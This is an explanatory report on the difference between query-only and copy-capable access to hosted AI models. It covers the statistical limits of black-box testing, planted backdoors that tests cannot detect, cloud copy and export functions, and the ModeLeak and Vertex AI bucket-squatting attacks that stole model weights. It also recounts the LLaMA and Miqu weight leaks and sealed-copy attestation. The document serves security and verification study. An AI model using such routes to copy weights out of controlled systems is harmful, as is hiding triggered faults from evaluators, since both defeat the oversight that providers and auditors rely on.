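# Query-only access to a hosted AI model, and what changes when the interface can also copy the model

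## What an outsider can do with queries alone, and with a copy

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a neural network that runs on its provider's computers while other people use it over the internet. The provider decides which requests outsiders may send to the machines that hold the model. Most services only accept questions and return answers, but a few will also copy the whole model onto another computer. This difference matters to people who want to check what a model is and how it behaves, and just as much to people who want to take the model without permission.

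A neural network consists of many simple units, arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are right. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But the finished weights are a set of files, and anyone who has those files and the architecture (the plan of how the units connect) can run the model.

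Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one, usually with some randomness. The network then runs again on the lengthened text. Outsiders use the model through an application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other software.

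### Two functions

Two API functions matter for checking or stealing a model. `query(x)` returns the model's output on input `x`, and `copy(destination)` copies its weights to another machine. A query-only interface offers `query` but not `copy`.

A single successful call to `copy` can replace any number of calls to `query`, because whoever holds the weights can run the model. They can also read the network's internal values as it runs, and change the weights. Queries return only answers, so even a million of them don't give a customer the model.

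Every large provider uses `copy` internally, since one machine cannot serve millions of people. A query-only interface just prevents outsiders from calling it. What outsiders can do therefore depends mostly on who may call `copy` and where the copy is stored. Some cloud services let customers duplicate a model but keep the duplicate inside the service, while an export goes to storage that the caller controls. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) similarly break down access in general into which group gets which kind of access to which part of a model.

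Four roles recur in these cases. The provider runs the model, and the customer pays to use it. The verifier, who may be a regulator, an academic or a hired evaluator, wants to establish some fact about the model. The thief wants more than the provider has agreed to give. One person can have several roles. A customer who suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper model becomes a verifier, and a thief may well start as a paying customer.

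### What a query-only service hides

In practice, `query(x)` rarely returns the bare output of one network. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what else may affect the response: a system prompt (instructions the provider places before the user's text), input and output filters, web search, several models in place of one, and undisclosed rules for picking tokens. The provider can also change the version without changing the model's name. The paper cites a study that tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers. Scores under the same model name differed by as much as 60% between versions.

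Small changes in this outer layer can be hard to tell from changes in the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. One was an instruction in the system prompt to give shorter answers, which lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

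Routing hides which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Some providers disclose more. When Anthropic's safety classifiers decline an API request, the API can pass it to a second model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response names the model that answered, though the customer still relies on the provider to name it correctly.

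The provider may not know what it is serving either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how, in August 2025, requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began reaching servers set up for a different purpose. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A separate fault on one type of chip inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, and even with full access to its own machines, it took weeks to diagnose the faults. Outsiders could not see how many copies there were or which one had answered them.

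Those were accidents, but a case at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was deliberate. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that when the system detected a request for help with frontier AI development, it weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics learned of it from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, and after they protested, the company said it would make the restriction visible. A user who saw only the answers would have been unlikely to discover it.

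### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each token. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the values its units take as it processes an input), its gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further. The paper also describes an intermediate form, de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model but cannot take a copy of the weights.

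| Access | Send queries | See token probabilities | Use activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grey-box | Yes | Often | Some activations at most | No |
| De facto white-box | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the provider's machines | No |
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The de facto row matters most here because it separates studying a model from possessing it. Terminology varies, however. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has a deployed model's logs and system prompts but none of its internals.

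### What a verifier may want to know

Queries alone are enough to show how a model behaves on the inputs somebody has tried, which is the easiest thing to establish about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get black-box access as a minimum, since it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and lets them apply one standard procedure to many systems. If a service gives dangerous instructions once, that is enough to show that it can. For this purpose the live service may even be better than a copy, because customers use the model with its filters and system prompt, which a bare set of weights lacks. However, the finding applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test.

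Finding out which model is running is a different problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) starts from the fact that the advertised model would produce each possible answer with a certain probability, so the verifier must judge whether the answers received fit those probabilities. One answer is very weak evidence, since many models could have written it. A provider can also cheat on only a fraction of requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response will reveal this. A copy of the advertised model gives the verifier something to compare the answers with, but it does not show what the provider has loaded on its machines.

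Then there is behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, and this is where the arithmetic turns unpleasant. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and a tester draws inputs at random from the same pool. Each query misses the fault with probability 0.999999. The chance that 10,000 independent queries all miss it is

0.999999^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99.

If a share ε of inputs triggers a fault, m random queries find it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m, so a tester who sends far fewer than 1/ε queries will almost certainly report a clean result. Srivastava (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that keeping the chance of a miss down to η takes about ln(1/η)/ε queries. For a fault triggered by one input in a million, that means about 3 million queries to be 95% sure of seeing it and 4.6 million to be 99% sure.

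*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, even a one-in-a-million fault would appear about a thousand times daily.

All this assumes that test inputs resemble real ones, and often they don't. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and sold to somebody who lives in the snow. Suppose a safe model and a faulty one give identical outputs except on trigger inputs. Let δ be the triggers' share of real inputs, ε their share of test inputs, and L the extra harm they cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models' true risks differ by δL, but until a test query hits a trigger, the tester has the same evidence about both and so must give both the same estimate. Srivastava uses this to show that after m random tests, any method of estimation has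 a worst-case average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. If triggers make up one real input in a hundred and do the maximum harm, but are so rare in testing that 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss them, that error is at least about 0.0025, a quarter of the difference in risk between the two models.

In the worst case, a tester does no better by choosing each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered among the inputs as if at random, m chosen queries find one with probability at most mε, which is again 1% in the example.

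Real faults are seldom so well hidden, however. They tend to cluster around topics and phrasings, which helps guide a search. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely individual prompts were to produce a bad response, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more prompts. From a small test they could forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) combined directed search with probability estimates on twelve models, looking for prompts that made the models consume excessive resources. The estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts, so the odds of a rare failure depend partly on what users send, which a tester has to guess.

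An outsider can test a model much more thoroughly with a copy than with queries alone. They can run 3 million tests with no rate limit and without the provider watching, and can use gradients to search for bad inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, but that understanding its internal computation can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Someone who has the weights may still not understand that computation, however. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) gives Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of a "white-box undetectable" planted fault, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish the tampered network from a clean one, even given its full description. A copy also doesn't include the provider's logs, which are the best record of what real users ask.

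### What a thief may take

The most limited form of model theft is unauthorized use, for instance with someone else's password or API key. The thief gets answers under the same filters and limits as the customer, and loses access when the provider cancels the password or key.

A thief can also use queries to build an imitation that keeps working after their account is cancelled. They collect the model's answers and train another network on them, a technique called distillation. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes between task accuracy, which means doing the job as well as the original, and fidelity, which means giving the same answers, mistakes included. Task accuracy is probably enough for commercial purposes. However, the imitation still doesn't match the original exactly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites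 an experiment in which the imitator had the original training data and all the training settings, but the replica reached a fidelity of only 93.4% because training involves chance.

The most an outsider can obtain is the exact weights. The next best result is what the 2019 paper calls functionally equivalent extraction, a reconstruction that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Its file may still differ from the original, because renumbering the units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing any output. The paper achieved such a reconstruction from queries for two-layer networks, which are tiny compared with a modern language model. With `copy`, the size of the network hardly matters, because one call, or one break-in with the same effect, delivers all the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented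 theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### What the provider loses when a copy gets out

A provider that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit how fast they send requests, investigate abuse, cut off users, update the safeguards and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that none of them apply to a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the copy can remove the safety training, connect the model to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

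A model is harder to update once outsiders have copies. Anthropic fixed the faults it found in 2025 on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. If those customers had been running their own copies, each would have had to learn of the fix and choose to apply it. Recalling a model is even harder than updating it. Websites can delete a leaked or published model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the files keeps them. Developers can try to mark a model to trace others derived from it, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges such marks harder to sustain once the weights are public.

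The provider suffers these losses only if the copy leaves its machines. For this reason, Shevlane recommends structured access in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. Under this policy, outsiders can study a model in depth while the developer keeps control of it and can still withdraw it if it does harm.

However, withdrawing a model can stop outsiders from verifying earlier results. Michaelov and colleagues point out that both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number test have since gone offline, so nobody can now repeat the experiment. A researcher with a copy could still repeat it.

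## Cloud services that copy and export models on request: Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI

Amazon and Google both let cloud customers call `copy` on some models. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and other developers through a single API, and customers can fine-tune some of them on their own data. Google's Vertex AI lets customers train, store and deploy models. Bedrock's copy function keeps the duplicate on Amazon's machines. Vertex AI has a similar function and can also export some models as files, which customers can run elsewhere.

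### Why customers want copies

Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions, such as Ireland or Northern Virginia. By default, a Bedrock model is available only in the region and account where the customer created it, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*. This is inconvenient for a company with users on several continents.

In a 2025 blog post, republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Bridging the gap between development and production*, AWS employees Ishan Singh and Neeraj Lamba gave several reasons to copy a model. A model close to its users responds faster. Copies in several regions can share the load, and if one region fails, a copy elsewhere can take over. Some customers have to keep their data in a particular place, so they need the model there too. Many companies also use separate accounts for experiments and for the finished product, so they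 have to copy a model to the live account after it passes its tests.

Copying a model gives every region the same weights, whereas retraining it in each region would probably produce slightly different models. Google Cloud's *Copy a model in Vertex AI Model Registry* warns that training involves chance, so the same data is unlikely to produce an identical model twice. Since the copies share the same weights, a company that has tested one already knows a good deal about the others. It still has to check each live service, because a badly configured server can make a good model's answers worse, as Anthropic found in August 2025.

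For all these purposes, the copy can stay inside the cloud service. Other customers need the files themselves. An app that must work offline needs the model on the phone, and a customer who wants to change cloud providers needs a version that the new provider can load.

### How Bedrock copies a model

Bedrock's copy function is called `CreateModelCopyJob`. AWS's *CreateModelCopyJob* lists five fields that a request can contain:

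| Field | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `sourceModelArn` | Yes | The identifier of the model to copy |
| `targetModelName` | Yes | A name for the copy |
| `modelKmsKeyId` | No | The key that will encrypt the copy |
| `targetModelTags` | No | Labels for the copy |
| `clientRequestToken` | No | A code that prevents a second copy if the customer sends the same request twice |

A Bedrock copy request has no field for the destination. AWS's *Copy a model to a Region* explains that the customer sends the request to the region where they want to use the model, so they can copy it only to Bedrock's own regions. Bedrock returns an identifier for the copying job and no part of the model.

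With that identifier, the customer can look up the job later. The record described in AWS's *GetModelCopyJob* includes the source account and model, the new model, its encryption key, the time of the request and whether the job succeeded. A company can use these records to trace where a copy came from. An outside verifier could use them too, but would have to trust AWS to report them accurately.

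Permission to copy a model is separate from permission to query it, so an employee can use a model every day without having the right to copy it. In AWS, permissions belong to roles, which are identities that people or programs take on to do a particular job. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* (2026) lists the minimum permissions a role needs for copying, which are to start a copy job, look one up and list them all. An administrator can limit these permissions to named models and certain regions.

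Encryption adds a second check. Bedrock encrypts all the custom models it stores. By default AWS holds the key, and customers can't view it or audit its use. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that customers can instead create a key in AWS's key management service and decide who may use it. Copying may then involve two keys, in which case the role that makes the copy needs permission to decrypt the original with one and encrypt the duplicate with the other.

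AWS recommends that customers restrict the keys that encrypt their models so that the keys work only through Bedrock. Someone with permission to decrypt can then have Bedrock copy or run the model, but can't use the key on files anywhere else. Bedrock gets one kind of permission to use the key for as long as the model is in use, and another that expires at the end of a single task, such as a copy job.

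A key of this kind also lets the customer disable the model by withdrawing Bedrock's access to the key, without which Bedrock cannot open the model. However, a copy encrypted under a different key would still work.

### Copying between Bedrock accounts

Bedrock customers can also share a model with another account, but only if both accounts belong to the same organisation (a group of accounts that one company manages together), according to AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models*. The owner shares the model through AWS's Resource Access Manager, and the receiving account then accepts it. If the owner encrypted the model with their own key, they must also let the receiving account decrypt it.

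Singh and Lamba explain that before the receiving account can run a model it has accepted, it has to copy the model to a region and then buy reserved computing capacity there. Bedrock rejects the copy job if it doesn't offer reserved capacity for that model in the chosen region.

Owners can share only models they fine-tuned within Bedrock, not the original models Bedrock offers or models imported from outside. The function is therefore of little use for giving a model to an independent auditor. The auditor's account would also have to join the company's organisation, and even then the auditor could only query the copy.

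AWS's *Supported Regions and models for model copy* lists the models whose fine-tuned versions customers can copy, including four of Amazon's Nova models, seven of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. For sharing between accounts, *Supported Regions and models for model sharing* lists only Claude 3 Haiku and one of Amazon's Titan models. It notes that customers can't share a second Titan model because they can't copy it to a region.

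A company can copy its fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Haiku to any of six Bedrock regions without holding Anthropic's weights. Each copy answers queries just as the original did, so the company still has only black-box access. A thief with the company's password might make extra copies and run up a large bill, but couldn't use this function to take the model out of Bedrock.

### Copying and exporting on Vertex AI

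Google's `models.copy` copies a model to another location or project. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects, and one company may have many. The customer identifies the source model and sends the request to the destination.

According to Google Cloud's instructions, the copy loses the original's version labels, custom identifier, encryption settings and any existing evaluations. The customer also has to deploy the copy before it can run. Because the evaluations are missing, anyone who wants to rely on the copy has to go back to the original to find out how it was tested. Vertex AI records which model and version the copy came from in a field that customers can't edit, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page.

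Copying a model between Google Cloud projects requires the owner of the source project to give the destination project's service account the right to *export* models. A service account is an identity that software uses in place of a person. Google Cloud's instructions grant this right over the whole source project, so a company that wants a second team to copy one model may also let that team's service account export others. Bedrock's permissions, by contrast, can specify which models a role may copy.

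A separate function, `models.export`, writes a model to a location the customer chooses in Google's Cloud Storage, and the customer can download it from there. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page for this function, an export can include the model's own files and the container image, the packaged software that runs the model. The customer can also choose the format if the model supports more than one.

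A Vertex AI model can be exported only if its `supportedExportFormats` field lists at least one format. Customers can read the field but can't change it, so Google decides which models qualify. Some formats let customers run the model on Android phones, iPhones, web browsers or the Edge TPU, Google's chip for small devices. Another format covers models that customers trained with their own code, and another covers tuned models from Model Garden, Google's catalogue of ready-made models.

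Customers can also export models they didn't train. A second function, described on Google Cloud's *Method* page for publishers' models, writes the weights of a publisher's model to the customer's storage. It accepts the names of models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for download. For a public model, this export saves the customer some work but gives them nothing they couldn't have downloaded from Hugging Face.

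| Function | What it copies | Where the copy goes | Does the customer get the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock `CreateModelCopyJob` | A fine-tuned model that the customer owns or has received from another account | Another Bedrock region | No |
| Vertex AI `models.copy` | A model in the customer's registry | Another location or project in Vertex AI | No, unless they can also export it |
| Vertex AI `models.export` | A model with at least one supported export format | The customer's storage | Yes |
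| Vertex AI export for publishers' models | A publisher's model, such as one from Hugging Face | The customer's storage | Yes |

The last column matters most to a verifier. A verifier can run an exported file as a reference copy, a trusted version to compare with what a service returns. A copy that stays inside the service only gives the verifier a second model to query.

### Which models may leave

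Customers can fine-tune Nova, Amazon's family of proprietary models, in SageMaker AI, an AWS service for building and training models. In *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, AWS promises that every model a customer builds "stays yours" and remains in the customer's own AWS account. But *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* says these models must stay in a storage bucket (a named container for files) that Amazon manages. Bedrock fetches the model from there when the customer wants to use it. Customers also can't log in to the main training machine, a restriction that *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* attributes to "security controls".

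So the customer owns the tuned model in a commercial sense without having the files. Amazon has reason to withhold them, because a fully fine-tuned Nova contains nearly everything Amazon paid to train into the original, and anyone who obtained them would have Amazon's model too.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its 1.1 trillion weights. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that developers may modify it, run it on their own hardware and build it into commercial products, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's artificial general intelligence unit, told the launch audience that "having access to the model weights puts you in control of AI", according to ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. He said customers wanted to run models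 on their own hardware or customise them, and worried about relying on the few companies, mostly Chinese, that supply open-weight models.

The same policy covers models that customers build from open weights. AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI* says that customers who fine-tune models such as Llama or Qwen own and control the weights, so they aren't locked into one system for running the model. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, also lets users download the checkpoints they have trained. What customers can take away may therefore depend on which service they used. If they fine-tune a Llama model in SageMaker AI, they keep the weights, but if they do so in Bedrock, AWS stores the model for them.

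Some Bedrock customers already have the model's weights because they trained the model elsewhere and imported it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, another republished AWS post, explains that research teams typically keep such weights in their own storage buckets. A team in another account can use the model once it has permission to read the bucket, so that permission serves the same purpose as a copy function.

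Google similarly restricts which models customers can export. It allows exports of models that customers trained with their own code, some tuned models from its catalogue, and publishers' models for which it offers the weights. It has not allowed exports of other tuned language models, but in 2024 security researchers showed that parts of those models could still be extracted.

### ModeLeak

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two flaws in Vertex AI and reported them to Google, which has since fixed both. In *ModeLeak*, Unit 42 reports that the export button in Google's control panel worked for ordinary machine-learning models but was greyed out for a fine-tuned language model.

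One of the flaws was in custom training jobs, which let customers run their own code on Vertex AI. The code ran under a service account that, by default, could read all the storage buckets and datasets in the customer's project. Someone whose only relevant permission was to create a training job could therefore read data that their own role didn't let them read, including any model files in those buckets.

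The other flaw exposed the language models. When a customer deploys a model, Vertex AI runs it in a *tenant project*, which Google owns and uses to host that customer's deployments. Unit 42's researchers altered a model to give them control of the machine running it, then deployed it in their own test environment. This gave them the permissions of the service account that Vertex AI used to serve predictions.

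These permissions were read-only, and the researchers failed when they tried to create, change and delete things in the system that ran the models. However, the account could read the storage that held every model deployed from the test project, although it needed access only to the one it was serving. The researchers copied them all. For the tuned language models, they got the adapters, the small sets of extra weights in which Vertex AI stores the results of fine-tuning.

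An adapter is worth less than a whole model because it can't run without the base model it was made for, and Unit 42 did not report taking any of Google's base models. For the customer, though, the adapter may be the valuable part, because it holds what the model learned from the company's own data. The adapter may also expose some of that data. AWS warns customers that fine-tuned models can repeat some of their training data in their answers.

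An attacker would also have needed access to the project. In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker puts an altered model in a public repository and waits for a company to deploy it. Once running, that model could send out every other model in the same project. Unit 42 advised companies to let very few people deploy models in projects that hold sensitive ones, to check each model before deploying it, and to keep test systems separate from live ones. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for this kind of problem, so it had an interest in making the danger sound serious, but Google changed its systems in response.

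ModeLeak shows why a provider can't prevent copying just by removing the export function from the menu. A server has to load a model's weights before it can answer anything, so some account must be able to read the weight files. Any program that controls that account and can send data out can make a copy. Removing the export function stops customers who follow the rules and may stop a thief who has only a customer's password, but it doesn't stop a thief who has taken over the account that reads the files.

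This also applies to query-only services. Whether someone can copy their models out depends on which people and programs can read the weights and where those programs can send data. The security levels that the think tank RAND has proposed for model weights therefore cover storage and staff as well as the interface.

### The upload flaw of 2026

The attacker in ModeLeak needed either a role in the customer's project or a customer willing to deploy a stranger's model. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) reports a later Unit 42 finding of a flaw that an attacker could exploit without either, in the Python software kit that developers use to work with Vertex AI.

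When a developer uploaded a model, the kit first placed the files in a temporary storage bucket. If the developer hadn't chosen a bucket, the kit derived a name from the project's identifier and region. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not whether it belonged to the developer. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who had already claimed the name would receive the model.

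At this point, the attacker would have had a copy of the uploaded model without anyone granting permission to export it. They could also replace the files with others containing hostile code. Hadad measured a gap of about 2.5 seconds between the upload and when Vertex AI read the files, and an automated program replaced them in about 1.4 seconds. When the developer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran on Google's servers.

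Unit 42 confirmed the attack in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit. It worked only if the developer had not specified a bucket, the default bucket did not already exist in that region, and the attacker knew the project's identifier, which is often public. The Hacker News notes that a missing default bucket is common when a project is new to Vertex AI in a region. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. In February 2026, Google had patched a separate flaw that involved predictable bucket names and also allowed model theft.

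Once the hostile code was running, the attack continued much as in ModeLeak. The code obtained the credentials of a service account named `custom-online-prediction`, as in the earlier research. In Hadad's tests, this account could read files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. Hadad does not report reaching models in other customers' tenant projects.

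Google fixed the upload in two stages. On 31 March 2026 it added a random string to the bucket's name so attackers could no longer predict it, and on 15 April it added the missing check on who owns the bucket. The faulty code was in software that customers had installed, so they had to update it themselves, including any copies in notebooks and automated training systems. Hadad mentions no change to what the service account is allowed to read. If someone finds another way to run code under that account, the other models in the project may still be exposed.

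## Copies handed to outside parties: the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, and sealed copies

The flaws in Vertex AI let an attacker take a model from a cloud service. Meta and the French company Mistral AI lost control of models after giving copies to outsiders they had chosen. Google now offers some customers sealed copies, which they can run in their own buildings but can't read.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company was sharing them because researchers had too little access to large models to understand how and why they worked, which hindered efforts to reduce bias and false statements.

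Meta therefore let approved researchers download the weights, which amounts to letting them call `copy` with their own computers as the destination. Applicants could come from universities, government, civil society or industrial laboratories, and Meta decided on each application individually. The licence allowed only noncommercial research.

The files stayed contained for about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Some 4chan users soon said they were running LLaMA on their own machines. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone also asked Meta, on its page at the code-sharing site GitHub, to add the torrent link.

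The leak may have come from an approved researcher or from someone who got the files another way. Meta's spokesperson told CyberScoop only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

Meta could still use copyright law. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice (Meta, 2023) against `llama-dl`, a project it accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. The firm alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories. The notice could not remove copies of LLaMA that people had already saved.

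In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent a leak. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead. A sandbox is a restricted environment on Meta's own machines where researchers could run the model.

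The senators accepted that full copies help researchers, but worried that criminals could keep using a model that Meta no longer controlled. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA complied. The misuse they could cite after three months was fairly mild, such as people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder, though they warned that the full extent was not yet known.

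Chris Meserole, who worked on AI policy at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". Malicious users could get it easily, while members of the public who respected the licence still could not. Verification had the same problem, since anyone willing to ignore the licence could now examine LLaMA's weights, but an outside auditor who respected it still had to apply to Meta.

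The leak did not make Meta more secretive. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research, and in July 2023 it released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Meta changed course only in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. In October it announced two more closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and three days later it released the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) links the closed models to Zuckerberg's push to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and doesn't mention the leak.

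### Mistral's "Miqu"

Mistral gave its model to far fewer people. In 2023 it retrained Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the main training in September, on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B. Around 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted the model made for these customers on Hugging Face under the name `miqu-1-70b`. The model therefore stayed private for at most four months.

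A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a cheaper machine. Another user soon converted the files back to a full-precision format, which is more convenient for fine-tuning, but the conversion could not restore the lost detail.

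Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He added that the leaked version was quantised and watermarked, and that Mistral had distributed this old model "quite openly". A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model but doesn't stop anyone from running it. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can also identify the customer responsible for a leak.

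Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask the site to remove the files, and they were still up when VentureBeat published its article. The leak posed little threat to Mistral because the model was months old and the company had better ones on the way.

Mistral also kept sharing weights after the leak. A month later it launched its flagship, Mistral Large, through its own API and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) offered customers with the most sensitive uses a version to run on their own systems, "with access to our model weights". Willison (2025) describes the same arrangement for Mistral Medium 3, a closed model that customers could host themselves on four or more GPUs. Mistral has since published other models openly, including Mistral Large 3, which Microsoft says was released under Apache 2.0,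 a licence that allows free commercial use.

Mistral AI (2026) relies on a contract with customers who run its products themselves. Under terms that took effect on 25 March 2026, it may audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, and inspect the customer's premises and computers. These audits can continue for a year after the agreement ends. If an audit uncovers unauthorised copies, Mistral can order the customer to destroy them. Customers must also notify Mistral immediately if they suspect that someone has disclosed the weights, and then take reasonable steps to limit the damage at their own expense.

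These terms give a customer good reason to supervise its staff. But an audit covers only the customer's own machines, so Mistral could not use one to retrieve a file that strangers had downloaded from 4chan. And an employee who leaks a model anonymously may not be thinking about the employer's contract.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed another leak or theft of a closed model's weights between the Miqu leak and early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its files, or may notice and keep quiet.

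### How a sealed copy works

Ordinary encryption would not have stopped either leak. It protects files on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and whoever controls the computer can normally read its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps part of the memory secret even from the machine's owner and can prove to someone elsewhere which software is running in that memory.

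A developer who wants to place a sealed model on a customer's server would typically proceed as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the customer, but keeps the key. Anyone who copies the files at this stage gets unreadable data.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its software image, the package of programs it will run. The measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from the whole package. Changing even one character of the software would produce a different hash.
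3. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, and the server sends this to the developer. This is remote attestation.
4. The developer checks the statement and, if the hash matches the approved software, sends the key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering queries.

The signed statement needs more than the hash, because a dishonest customer could record a valid one and send it again later. To prevent this, the developer first sends a random number *r*. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and puts the public one, *p*, in the statement. The processor then signs *h*, *r* and *p* together, where *h* is the hash. The developer releases the key to the weights only if

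- the signature comes from a genuine processor,
- *h* equals the hash of the approved image, and
- *r* is the number the developer has just sent.

The developer uses the public key *p* to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. Only the virtual machine that holds the matching private key can undo this encryption, so the customer can't get the weights' key by intercepting the message.

Intel (2025) defines attestation as demonstrating that a program is "properly instantiated" on a platform. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* says that the company issues the certificates used in remote attestation and publishes lists of those it has revoked. A developer who uses this system therefore has to trust Intel to identify genuine processors, in addition to trusting the cryptography.

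Large language models also need GPUs, so the weights would be exposed if the protection covered only the main processor. Google Cloud describes a service that encrypts data as it moves between the processor and the GPU. One customer it quotes wanted signed proof that both were running in protected mode.

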